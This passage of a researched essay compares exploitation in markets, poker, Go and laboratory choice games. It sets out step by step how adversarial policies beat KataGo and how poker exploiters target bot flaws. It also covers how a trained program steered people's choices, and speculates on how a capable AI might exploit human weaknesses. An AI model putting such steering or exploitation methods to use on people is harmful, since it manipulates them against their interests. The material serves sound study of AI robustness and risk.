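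SEBI barred Jane Street from trading in India and lifted the ban later in July 2025, after the firm deposited the money. Jane Street then asked the Securities Appellate Tribunal to make SEBI release more documents. On 21 October 2026 the tribunal reserved its decision on that request. SEBI said then that it was still investigating (Tiwari, *Jane Street appeal*), so it has made no final finding.

If the allegations are true, the firm's advantage came partly from its capital, which let it move the number that other traders were betting on. Such a scheme may not take exceptional ability. In September 2026, SEBI accused two related Indian entities of distorting prices with futures trades to profit on options in smaller, less liquid shares (*SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation*, The New Indian Express, 2026).

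### Does competition among exploiters protect their targets?

Economists have a theoretical reason to expect that competition among exploiters might limit what their victims lose. The academic who paid her dean $20 for each swap of contracts had nobody else to deal with. If rival deans could offer her the same swaps, they would undercut each other until the fee barely covered the paperwork. She would still keep swapping the same contracts, but it would cost her very little.

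Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove that no consumer in a competitive equilibrium makes a series of trades that leaves her with strictly less than she started with. Economists call such a series a Dutch book, which is a money pump in a market. In a competitive equilibrium, no trader can influence prices and competition has removed all excess profit. A monopolist could exploit the same consumers. The result holds even if consumers' wishes are wildly inconsistent over time, and whatever they believe about their own future behaviour. The main restriction on their preferences is time-separability, meaning that a consumer values a whole plan by adding up the value of what she gets at each date.

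A woman who wants to save in the morning and spend in the evening might pay a bank £10 each morning to lock up £100 and another £10 each evening to unlock it. A bank without rivals would take £20 a day from her. Rival banks would undercut one another until the fees matched their costs, so if locking and unlocking cost nothing, she would keep her £100.

If each step costs the bank £1, she loses £2 a day even under perfect competition, provided she expects each morning to leave the money alone. If she foresaw that she would take it out that evening, she would not pay to lock it up. In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) conclude more generally that, with transaction costs, Dutch books are plausible only for people who mispredict their own behaviour. Indian options traders pay substantial transaction costs, and many may have planned to stop sooner than they did.

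The theorem doesn't rule out other losses. The woman might spend her savings too early and regret it without ever falling for a Dutch book. The proof also assumes that no trader can move prices, which SEBI alleges Jane Street did. And it allows only for mistakes people make about themselves, whereas someone who buys an overpriced option is wrong about what the option will pay.

*Money Pumps in the Market* (Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2008) studies a mistake of that other sort. Each buyer looks at one person who has already bought a lottery ticket, and buys one if that person did well. Suppose a ticket costs £5 and pays £10 one time in four, so that it is worth £2.50 on average. A quarter of the buyers will look at a winner, and each of them will then pay £5 for a ticket worth half as much. Competition between sellers might lower the price, but Rubinstein and Spiegler show that the same exploitation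 can also happen over time within a market, through speculation in an asset with no intrinsic value. Earlier buyers' profits attract later buyers, whose money pays for those profits.

In India, about 12 per cent of the traders in SEBI's sample made money in the latest year, which gives other traders nearly a million winners to copy. Competition among firms can lower what traders pay for each bet, but it doesn't stop them from believing they will win.

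In London, competition among fast firms does not help the dealer, because one of them still collects the £2 however many join a race. It mostly raises what they spend on microwave links and faster hardware. The dealer's customers are better protected, because he competes with other dealers and would lose business if he widened his spread by much more than the races cost him. Exchanges could protect the dealer too by collecting orders over short intervals and matching them together in auctions, which would make a lead of a few microseconds worth almost nothing. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that market designs that eliminate latency arbitrage would cut the cost of trading by 17 per cent.

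### Leverage, repetition and exit

The size of the professionals' margin in India depends on what one divides it by. The table below uses SEBI's figures, with premiums (the prices paid for options) estimated from average daily turnover in index options over 250 trading days.

| Loss | Compared with | Basis points |
|---|---|---|
| London: all gains from races | Value of shares traded | 0.42 |
| India: individuals' losses before costs, ₹722 billion | Value of the shares underlying all contracts traded, ₹110,418 trillion | 0.07 |
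| India: individuals' losses on options before costs, ₹661 billion | Premiums on index options traded, about ₹176 trillion | 38 |

Both Indian rates are too low as measures of what individuals lose on their own trades, because the turnover includes trades between firms. The last rate would fall somewhat if the premiums included options on single shares. Comparing the two Indian rows is still useful. Measured against the underlying shares, the firms' margin is smaller than the cost of races in London. But each rupee of premium corresponds to more than ₹600 of shares, so a margin that is tiny relative to the shares is substantial relative to the premiums traders pay.

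Repeated trading multiplies the loss. A British saver who buys £10,000 of shares and sells them ten years later pays about £1 for the races in London. Indian options traders return much more often, since 59 per cent of turnover in index options takes place on the day the contract expires. An option buyer can lose no more than the premium on each option, but these losses add up. The 42 per cent of traders who were active on more than 100 days lost ₹276,000 each on average and bore 87 per cent of all losses, according to NDTV Profit's *SEBI Study*.

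These traders keep going because luck makes their losses hard to notice, whereas the losses from the laboratory money pumps were plain and people soon learned to avoid them. Suppose a trader stakes ₹1,000 on each of 400 bets a year, with a 49 per cent chance of doubling his stake and a 51 per cent chance of losing it. He loses ₹8,000 a year on average, but luck moves the result by about ₹20,000 in either direction, so roughly a third of such traders finish the year ahead. It would take 10,000 bets, or 25 years, for the average loss to reach two standard errors. The real odds must be worse, given how few Indian traders make money. Even so, more than 95 per cent of those who traded for four or five years running had lost money overall, so long experience did not protect them from losses.

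Many traders eventually leave. About 4.6 million people who had traded in the year to March 2025 did not trade in the next, and total losses fell by 18 per cent, though the average loss per trader rose slightly. For years before that, newcomers had more than replaced those who left, with 4.3 million people starting to trade in the year to March 2024. SEBI tightened the rules in November 2024, partly by limiting each exchange to weekly contracts on one index. Daily turnover in index options dropped at first, but by March 2026 it was about twice its April 2024 level.

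How much a stronger trader gained would depend on the kind of advantage it had. If one firm in London became a millisecond faster than its rivals, it would win nearly every race, but a typical race would still be worth about £2, because the profit is limited by the size of the dealer's offer and of the price move. A firm that could predict prices far better than anyone else would not face that limit. It could profit from offers that were up to date by every public measure, and its rivals could not compete the profit away without matching its predictions. Savers could still limit their losses by trading rarely, which takes no skill. Someone who trades every day with borrowed or leveraged money would have no comparable protection until he stopped.

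## Poker: superhuman players and opponents built to find weaknesses

Traders differ in speed, capital and skill, so their profits don't show how much each advantage is worth. Poker players can start every hand with the same number of chips, and nobody gains by acting a microsecond sooner. Researchers also measure winnings in a single unit, thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb). The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that begin each hand. If those bets are $50 and $100, a player who wins 100 mbb makes $10 a hand on average. This unit lets us compare how much a very strong all-round player wins with how much an exploiter wins by targeting one particular opponent.

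Most of the research uses heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game. Each player holds two private cards and shares up to five public ones, revealed over four rounds of betting. On each turn a player can fold (give up the hand and the chips already bet), call (match the opponent's bet) or raise by any amount up to all of their chips. Someone who folds every hand loses forced bets of $50 and $100 on alternate hands, an average of 750 mbb (thousandths of a big blind) per hand. Folding is therefore a form of exit with a known loss, and no player has to lose more than that to any opponent, however strong.

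### Equilibrium play

Two strategies are in equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only his own. Heads-up poker is zero-sum, meaning one player wins what the other loses. In such a game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy and alternates seats cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

An equilibrium player can still win a great deal, because poker players make mistakes that cost them money against anyone competent. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these from frequency mistakes, in which a player takes a sound action too often or too rarely. Suppose a player bluffs in the right situations but not often enough. An equilibrium opponent keeps calling at the usual rate and gains nothing from the flaw. An opponent who has noticed the flaw folds whenever the player bets, and so stops paying off the player's good hands. Programmers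 accept missing these gains because a player who departs from equilibrium to exploit someone becomes exploitable too.

### What Libratus and Pluribus took from professionals

In January 2017, Brown and Sandholm's program Libratus played 120,000 hands against four leading heads-up professionals over 20 days. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes the program's three parts. Before the match, Libratus played against itself to work out a strategy for a simplified version of the game. From the third betting round of each hand, it computed a more detailed strategy for the rest of that hand. Each night, it worked out better responses to about three bet sizes that the professionals had been using and its strategy covered poorly. It made almost no attempt to model the professionals' mistakes.

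Libratus won by 147 mbb a hand. At stakes of $50 and $100, that is $14.70 a hand and $1,766,250 in all, though the chips were not real money. The professionals shared a $200,000 prize pool, with more going to those who lost less. If the hands were independent, luck alone would produce a result this far from zero with probability 0.0002, which implies a standard error of about 40 mbb.

Two of the four had helped to beat an earlier Carnegie Mellon program, Claudico, in 2015. According to Engadget's *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017), the team studied the day's hands every night, and after six days they were within $50,000 of the lead. They then tried re-raising every hand, which they would never do in their usual games, and lost heavily. They also lacked the on-screen statistics they normally use online, so they couldn't tell whether Libratus had really started folding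 less. According to Spice and Allen's *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player* (2017), one of the players, Jimmy Chou, said that each weakness they found was gone the next day.

Libratus led by $459,154 after 49,240 hands, a rate of 93 mbb, and won about 185 mbb over the remaining hands. The nightly repairs may have helped, and the professionals were tired and hurrying by the end. But the difference between the two rates is only a little more than one standard error, so luck could also explain it.

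Pluribus (2019) played six-player poker, in which equilibrium strategies no longer guarantee that a player won't lose. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, by Brown and Sandholm, reports two experiments of 10,000 hands each. In one, Pluribus played against five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13, and won 48 mbb a hand, with a standard error of 25. In the other, five copies of Pluribus played against one professional at a time and won an average of 32 mbb a hand from him, with a standard error of 15.

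So few hands would normally give little evidence of skill. Brown and Sandholm (2019) explain in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that they reduced the effect of luck with a method called AIVAT. When chance or the program's own randomised strategy determines an outcome, AIVAT adjusts the score for how lucky that outcome was compared with the other possible outcomes. This leaves the expected score unchanged but cuts the variance by a factor of about nine, so 10,000 hands give about as precise an estimate as 90,000 would without AIVAT.

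Pluribus never changed its strategy during the experiment, and the professionals could track its habits from day to day. Its winnings stayed fairly steady, which suggests they found no weakness they could use. Two professionals each played against five copies of Pluribus. Chris Ferguson lost 25 mbb a hand, and Darren Elias lost 40. The researchers mention Ferguson's habit of folding in difficult, unfamiliar situations as one possible reason he lost less, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

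Strong professionals normally win about 50 mbb a hand, according to Provost and colleagues, presumably from weaker players. Pluribus therefore beat professionals by about as much as professionals beat their usual opponents, and Libratus beat them by three times as much. Even so, the professionals who faced Libratus lost only a fifth of what they would have lost by folding every hand.

Even a modest rate of loss adds up quickly over many hands. Each professional lost an average of about $22,000 in chips a day, slightly more than the $20,000 he started each hand with. Facebook AI, which worked on Pluribus with Carnegie Mellon, calculated that the program would have made about $1,000 an hour if each chip had been worth a dollar, which would have given people playing for their own money good reason to quit.

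### Local best response, step by step

An opponent designed to exploit a player's flaws can win much more. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested four programs that had played in the Annual Computer Poker Competition. Two were versions of the University of Alberta's Hyperborean, and the other two were Slumbot and Act1, which had come second and third in 2016. All four simplify the game before solving it. They treat similar hands as identical and consider only a few bet sizes, so they have to treat a bet of any other size as one of those few.

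Finding the true best response to such a program would take far too much computation. Lisý and Bowling instead used a short-sighted substitute, local best response, which works as follows:

1. At the start of a hand, the exploiter treats every pair of private cards that the target could hold as equally likely.
2. Each time the target acts, the exploiter looks up how often the target's strategy takes that action with each possible pair. It then updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. If the target raises with aces nine times as often as with a pair of twos, for example, a raise makes aces nine times likelier relative to the twos.
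3. On its own turn, the exploiter calculates its chance of winning if nobody bets again. This gives the value of calling.
4. For each bet it might make, it looks up which hands the target would fold, and calculates its chance of winning against the rest.
5. It takes the action with the highest expected gain, or folds if none is positive.

Suppose the pot holds 10 big blinds and the exploiter has a poor hand that wins 30 per cent of the time. Checking (declining to bet) is worth 3 big blinds. If the exploiter bets 10, the target will fold 60 per cent of the time, and the exploiter will win 20 per cent of the hands the target calls. The bet is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 10) = 4.4 big blinds, so the exploiter bluffs.

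The method plans only one action ahead. The table shows the losses in mbb, and the last column gives the largest loss under any set of bet sizes that Lisý and Bowling tried. Against Slumbot, a wider choice of bets did not increase the exploiter's winnings.

| Target | Exploiter can only fold or call | It can also bet the size of the pot or all its chips | Largest loss found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
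| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 4,020 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |

Each of the four programs would have lost less than a quarter as much if it had folded every hand. Yet fewer than 24 mbb separated the top three programs when they played one another in 2016. Those results gave almost no sign of the weaknesses and didn't even rank the programs by exploitability, since Act1 lost to Slumbot but proved harder to exploit.

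The exploiter's winnings depended heavily on how it searched. When it could use 56 bet sizes from the first round, it won only 574 to 763 mbb from Slumbot and the two Hyperboreans, because it made large bets before it had learned enough about the target's cards. When Lisý and Bowling made it wait until the third round to use those bet sizes, it won five to eight times as much.

The exploiter could also fail completely. Lisý and Bowling tried it on another program, which distinguished every hand but knew only a few bet sizes. When restricted to those sizes, the exploiter lost 536 mbb, although a full best response would have won 90. When it could use bet sizes the program didn't know, it won 2,403. A tester who tried only the restricted version would have seen the program win comfortably.

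Better design can remove some of these flaws. Brown and Sandholm compared two programs in a small version of poker. One rounded any bet size missing from its strategy to the nearest size included, and the other computed a new response to the bet, as Libratus did in the later rounds. A worst-case opponent could win 1,465 mbb from the first program and 119 mbb from the second.

### General strength compared with a targeted attack

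Libratus won 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb) from professionals, while local best response won between 3,302 and 5,062 mbb from leading programs, at least 22 times as much. At stakes of $50 and $100, Libratus won about $15 a hand and local best response more than $330. But they played different targets, so these results don't show how much more one would win than the other against the same player. The professionals may have been much harder to exploit than the programs, or much easier.

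Two results against Slumbot allow a closer comparison. In 2022, GTO Wizard AI, a near-equilibrium program from a company that sells poker training tools, beat Slumbot by an average of 194 mbb per hand over 150,000 hands. Local best response had taken about 21 times as much from the 2016 version. Slumbot may have changed in between, but probably not enough to explain the gap.

Higher general ability can't explain the gap either. Local best response is a crude player that lost to one program when it had the wrong bet sizes. Its advantage was that it could look up what its target would do with every possible hand, and the target never changed. No one can get the same information about a professional for all 1,326 pairs of cards he might hold.

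The result against the professionals is therefore less reassuring than it first appears. Libratus was much stronger than they were, but it mostly did not exploit their frequency mistakes. An equally strong opponent that also looked for those mistakes could have won at least as much from them, and perhaps far more.

### Language models as targets and exploiters

The best language models of early 2026 lost to GTO Wizard AI by slightly more than the professionals had lost to Libratus, and others lost by far more. Provost and colleagues had each model play 5,000 hands and used AIVAT to reduce the effect of luck on the results. GPT-5.3 did best, losing 160 mbb, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 308 and the much older GPT-4 lost 1,362. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) then gave newer models advice written by expert players, showing them only the parts relevant to each decision. This cut GPT-5.5's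 loss from 132 to 57 mbb and Claude Opus 4.6's from 204 to 80.

GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents, so these scores don't include what the models would lose to an opponent who exploited the actions they take too often or too rarely. Provost and colleagues think the models are probably highly exploitable, because they choose the action that looks best for the hand they hold and seldom vary it. For example, when GPT-5.3 re-raises before the public cards appear, it nearly always has one of the very best hands, so an opponent who notices this can fold.

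Games between language models give a different impression of their strength. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, ran 900,000 hands among ten models. They told the models to play close to equilibrium and depart from it only to exploit an opponent's habits. Each model could read the history of up to 100 hands, including the cards its opponent had held. GPT-5.2 won 466 mbb on average, while GPT-5 mini lost 949, more than it would have lost by folding every hand. Three models played in both studies:

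| Model | Average result against other language models (mbb) | Result against GTO Wizard AI (mbb) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | +271 | −600 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +176 | −223 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −152 | −301 |

Of the three models, Grok 4 did best against its peers and worst against GTO Wizard AI, the stronger player. The studies used different instructions and numbers of chips, and the models had no history to read when they played GTO Wizard AI, so these differences may explain some of the reversal. Much of Grok 4's average against its peers also came from large wins over a few opponents, and it came out ahead in only three of its nine pairings.

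It is hard to tell how much of these winnings came from exploitation and how much from generally better play. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) reports that some large models could beat programs that don't play an equilibrium strategy, but lost to one that does. Each pairing lasted only 100 games, which is very few for poker.

Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained a program against opponents with deliberate flaws, such as betting too aggressively, and let it read the earlier hands of each session. In Leduc poker it won about 1,000 mbb (thousandths of a big blind) a hand from such opponents, compared with about 500 for a similar program trained only against versions of itself. It also exploited flawed opponents that it had not met in training, and remained competitive with equilibrium players. Hiding the earlier hands from it roughly halved its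 winnings.

This exploiter learned its opponents' flaws by watching them play, so it did not need the access that local best response had. But it played against simple programs that never adapted, in games small enough for a computer to solve exactly. In 2019, Brown and Sandholm wrote that methods of this kind needed too many hands to match human exploiters in larger games. None of these newer studies tested such an exploiter against human players.

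## Go: weak players trained to beat a superhuman program

Local best response, a crude poker player, won because it could look up its target's strategy. A program with the same advantage can beat one that no human can match. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Their best one won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo when KataGo was set to play well above the level of the best humans.

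The programs trained to beat KataGo, called adversaries, play like beginners. According to the project's page *Human games*, Tony Wang, a novice, played two games against each of the two main adversaries. He beat the stronger one by 36.5 and 65.5 points and the other by more than 250 points each time. The stronger adversary also played over 2,300 games on a public Go server, which ranked it at about 17 kyu, a novice's grade. The adversaries were at a disadvantage in these games because they predicted people's moves as if people played like KataGo, but Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have won them many more games.

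The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the best humans, and a human novice beats the adversary. As in rock-paper-scissors, no single ranking of the players predicts who will win.

### How the adversaries learned

KataGo chooses its moves using a neural network and a search. The network suggests moves and estimates who will win from a given position. The search explores possible continuations, using the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. Each step of the search is called a visit, and more visits make KataGo stronger. Without search, it plays like a weak professional. The researchers' estimate of its rating at 512 visits a move implies that it would win about 97 per cent of its games against the top-ranked human.

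KataGo learned by playing against itself, while the adversary learned by playing against fixed copies of KataGo. The adversary trained only on its own turns in those games, so that it would learn to beat KataGo instead of imitating it. In a game it could only place stones or pass, like any other player. Its advantage was that it could run KataGo's network on any position and see which moves the network rated highest, though it couldn't see the numbers inside the network.

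When a Go program plans ahead, it normally chooses its opponent's moves the same way it chooses its own. The adversary instead used this access to draw KataGo's moves from KataGo's own network. This was only a rough model of KataGo, because in most of the games KataGo also searched before it moved. A full model would have had to repeat KataGo's entire search at each of its imagined turns, which would take far too much computation when that search is large.

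An untrained network would lose nearly every game to KataGo and so would have little to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore gave the adversary a curriculum of increasingly strong opponents. The adversary started against an early, weak version of KataGo that did no search, and moved on to a later version each time it won more than half its games. After it reached the latest version, the researchers roughly doubled KataGo's search at each stage, up to 131,072 visits a move. At most of these stages, the adversary had to win three quarters of its games to advance.

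Training the adversary took just under 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and about a million games, compared with KataGo's 57 million. Against KataGo with 4,096 visits, the adversary won 65 per cent of games after using 4.7 per cent of KataGo's computing power, 94 per cent after 7.6 per cent, and 96 per cent at the end. KataGo's losses thus rose steeply with the adversary's training budget, then levelled off because the adversary was already winning almost every game.

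### The pass attack

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by occupying all its liberties, the empty points next to it. The game ends after two passes in a row, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

The first adversary needed only 0.13 per cent of KataGo's computing power. It takes one corner and lets KataGo control nearly everything else, but scatters a few stones across KataGo's area. Then it passes, and KataGo passes too, which ends the game. Two human players would agree that the scattered stones were doomed, remove them and declare KataGo the winner. Under the computer rules in these games, the stones stay on the board, and an empty area that touches both colours counts for neither player. KataGo therefore scores nothing for much of its area,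 and the adversary wins with its corner.

KataGo without search lost 99.9 per cent of its games this way. In a sample of 250 games, its network estimated after its last stone that it had a better than 99.5 per cent chance of winning, by 135 points on average. One move later, it lost by an average of 86 points.

KataGo had trained under these rules, and the researchers had switched off its options for human-style scoring, so this was more than a technicality. But the flaw was easy to repair. When the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games. Even without the rule, 32 visits of search were enough to protect KataGo.

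### The cyclic attack

The researchers then trained a new adversary against the repaired KataGo, and it found a deeper flaw. The attack works as follows:

1. The adversary places a small group of stones in an area that KataGo dominates. By normal standards the group is as good as dead.
2. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo is far ahead on points and plays elsewhere.
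4. The adversary fills the ring's last liberties and captures it. The ring is so large that its loss decides the game.

In one game that an expert on the team analysed, the adversary began to encircle KataGo's ring of stones at move 74. KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might have found. In a typical game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until the last move before it.

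According to David Wu, who created KataGo, the network passes information between neighbouring points and seems to calculate a group's safety by adding up liberties along the chain of stones. When the stones form a ring, the chain has no end, so the network counts the same liberties repeatedly and rates the group as very safe. Wu estimates that this shortcut gives the right answer in more than 99.9 per cent of natural games, so training put little pressure on the network to learn a better method. Dai worries that human values may similarly fail on inputs that people rarely encounter in ordinary life.

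In a forum post that luigi quoted in *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu wrote that he had seen other Go programs misjudge large rings a couple of years earlier, and that the adversary was the first automated player to aim for such positions. Bringing about such a rare position in almost every game, as the adversary did, takes much more than knowing that programs misjudge it.

### Results against KataGo and other programs

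The adversary used 600 visits a move in all of these games, and played against KataGo without the rule on passing.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

With only 50 games in each of the last two rows, the difference between them could be luck. At ten million visits, KataGo takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Even that much search would not remove the flaw. The researchers took five positions from games KataGo had lost with a million visits, each at its last chance to win, and gave it a billion visits. It chose a losing move in all five.

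The adversary gives up most of the board to set its trap, so it usually either wins by a large margin or loses by a larger one. The project's page *Cyclic attack* has ten sample games played at 4,096 visits against KataGo with the passing rule. The adversary won eight, by 47.5 to 133.5 points, and lost two, by 155.5 and 231.5.

The adversary did much worse against programs it had never trained on, winning 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Both programs were playing at a level where the best humans almost never win, so even a win rate of 4 to 6 per cent suggests that they share the flaw.

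A person who understood the idea could apply it more widely. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was the strongest on its server at the time. In the remaining game he captured the ring but lost on points. He also won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, and beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. He even won after giving the server's program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

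Other players have used cyclic attacks to beat more programs. The project's *Vision transformer* page lists Sai, Golaxy and FineArt among the vulnerable programs. In the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, Go players worked out a method from the published games, and one of them used it to beat a KataGo program limited to 50 steps of search.

### What KataGo's record failed to predict

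Before the attack, KataGo's record was far stronger than any record of humans functioning among human exploiters. It had played tens of millions of games against itself, and many professionals and amateurs had used it for practice and analysis since 2019. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either flaw in that time. Its average loss to human players was close to zero, yet it lost nearly every game to an exploiter trained with a seventh of its own training budget. A long record of success against ordinary opponents, even excellent ones, therefore does not show that a player has low exploitability.

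The researchers acknowledge that KataGo may be unusually fragile. But Timbers and colleagues used a similar method to win 65 per cent of games against a copy of AlphaZero, another program that learned by playing itself. Wang and colleagues estimated that the copy's strength was between that of a top-300 human player and slightly superhuman.

In ordinary play, the gap between humans and programs remains large. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026, but he started each game with a two-stone advantage, worth about 18 points (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). He said he had asked for the handicap because humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). Pelrine, a much weaker player, had given a KataGo program nine stones and won, though he faced a different version and Shin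 did not use the cyclic attack. Nate Morse, a Go teacher, told Lantz in *go lives* that the best-known form of the attack no longer works on KataGo. In *Adversarial policies in Go*, however, a retrained adversary still won 65 per cent of games against a version from December 2023.

### Does a more able exploiter take more?

Because the adversary was so much weaker than KataGo, the case shows that an exploiter need not be generally stronger than its target. For the same reason, it cannot by itself show that an exploiter can extract more as the capability gap grows. Citing it as a preview of what a superhuman AI could do to people reverses the gap, since the AI would be stronger than the people it exploited.

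Some of the study's results bear on how much general ability matters. Extra search makes a Go program stronger in ordinary play, but giving the adversary more than 600 visits a move did not raise its win rate and may have lowered it. Extra search did help KataGo defend itself, but raising its visits more than 2,000-fold, from 4,096 to ten million, cut the adversary's win rate only from 97 to 72 per cent. Some of this drop may have occurred because the adversary's model of KataGo ignored search and so became less accurate as KataGo searched more.

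Being weaker sometimes protected the target. Late in training, the adversary won less often against an early version of KataGo than it had earlier. The team's expert thinks this version was no better at detecting the trap but made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, some of which happened to save the ring.

Other details suggest that a more able exploiter would have done somewhat better. The expert examined ten games that the adversary lost and found that it had missed a chance to capture the ring in four of them. Against KataGo with a million visits, the adversary lost nine of 50 games, five of them after reaching a winning position. When the researchers gave it a fuller model of KataGo's search, it found the right move in all five. If it had won those five games, its win rate would have been 92 per cent instead of 82. A more able exploiter with the same training and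 access could also copy the adversary's strategy, so it should not do worse.

General ability might matter most for finding a flaw. Human experts had used the program for years without turning the ring problem into a way of winning, and the adversary needed about a million games to do so. Once the games were public, a strong amateur could learn the attack by studying them. Exploits of this kind are much harder to discover than to pass on. If a very capable AI found a similar weakness in people, ordinary swindlers or much less capable AI systems might be able to use it.

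### How people differ from KataGo

An AI model that anyone can download is as exposed to this kind of practice as KataGo was. People are harder targets because they learn from losing, nobody can copy them, and they can refuse to play. A stronger adversary could weaken some of these protections more easily than others.

KataGo lost a thousand games in a row to the same trick because it did not learn from one game to the next. Shin, by contrast, adapted between games in his match against KataGo. In the first game, an unusual early move by KataGo threw him off, and he said it made a month of preparation useless. Two days later he changed his opening. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, he followed a known sequence of more than 50 moves without error, which settled a quarter of the board before KataGo could complicate the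 game. He won that game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

People can learn this way only if they play again and can see why they lost. An adversary could prevent this by using each trick only once on each person, or by saving it for a single large loss. People would then have to learn from one another's losses, as they do when they warn each other about a scam. The adversary could also set traps that are harder to see in time. When the Go adversary beat KataGo at low search, KataGo's last chance to escape came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture. At ten million visits, it came 8.4 moves before, so the adversary had apparently learned to set deeper traps for a target that looked further ahead.

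At present, people get more protection from the fact that no one can train against copies of them. Playing the adversary's million training games against one person, at an hour a game and eight hours a day, would have taken about 350 years, and the person would have changed during that time. In the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, the writer compared Pelrine's use of machine-found weaknesses to ordinary computer preparation for a chess match against the champion Magnus Carlsen. A commenter doubted that someone who found a winning line by querying a simulator of Carlsen millions of times would really have beaten him.

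No such simulator of a person exists, but an exploiter could practise on a rougher model built from records of human behaviour, or spread its attempts over many people who share a flaw. The Go results suggest that a rough model can work but has limits. The adversary beat KataGo at ten million visits using a model that left out KataGo's search entirely, but it won only about one game in twenty against other programs, whose networks differed from the one in its model. Pelrine did far better against such programs, presumably because he understood the general idea and could adapt it to each opponent. A more capable adversary might be able to do the same with people, and would then need a less exact model of each person.

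KataGo also had to accept every game. Being able to quit would not have helped it much, since its predicted chance of winning usually stayed high until it was too late, and a stronger adversary might also keep people confident for longer. But a person can also refuse for reasons unrelated to how the interaction seems to be going. Someone who never sends money to people she hasn't met is safe from a long investment scam even if she would have believed it. An adversary would first have to persuade her to drop that rule.

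## Laboratory games in which a machine learns to steer human choices

An exploiter that can't practise on copies of a person can still practise on a model built from records of people's choices. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained programs this way for three simple games, and the programs steered people in all three. The strongest result came from a game in which two options carried equal rewards, where people chose the option the program was steering them toward 70 per cent of the time.

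### How the adversary learns

The method has three stages:

1. People play the ordinary version of a game, with no adversary. The researchers fit a recurrent neural network to the records. This network keeps a running summary of what a player has done and received so far, and uses it to predict the player's next choice.
2. The researchers freeze this model of a player and train a second program, the adversary, against it. On each turn, the adversary reads the model's summary and decides what will happen next, such as which choice will pay. It scores whenever the model behaves as the researchers specified, and over hundreds of thousands of training steps it learns to plan for the whole game.
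3. New people play against the trained adversary. The model now makes no choices of its own. It follows what each person does and updates its summary, which the adversary reads as before.

Training directly on people would have been too slow and taken far too many games.

### Two options with equal rewards

In the first game, a person chooses between two squares 100 times. Each choice produces either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. The adversary tries to make the person choose one square, the target, as often as possible. Before each choice, it decides whether each square would pay if chosen. It must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, so it can't reward only the target.

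Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the model to 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others, who chose the target option 70 per cent of the time. Equal rewards might be expected to produce 50 per cent.

The adversary mainly exploits the fact that players see only the result of the square they choose, so a reward on the other square has no influence unless they collect it. In simulated games, the adversary began with a run of rewards on the target. Once the player settled there, it assigned the other square's rewards while the player was not choosing that square, and rewarded the target only occasionally to save rewards for later. If the player switched to the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. One simulated player tended to return to the target right after an unrewarded try of the other square, and the adversary learned to place a reward on the other square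 just after the player had left it.

These tactics work only on someone who learns from the results. A person who made every choice by coin toss would pick the target half the time and collect 25 rewards on average, whatever the adversary did. Learning helped Shin recover after his first loss to KataGo, because he could see that he had lost and roughly why. But in the laboratory game, the adversary controls the evidence people learn from, and they get no sign that they are missing rewards.

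The adversary did better against its own model, which chose the target 76.4 per cent of the time. About three quarters of its effect therefore carried over to people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the effect may have dropped because the people they tested differed from those who supplied the data. A drop can also be expected more generally, because the adversary learns to exploit the model's errors as well as its accurate predictions. It can also lead the model into situations that seldom arose in ordinary play, where the predictions are least reliable. The researchers kept their networks small to limit this problem.

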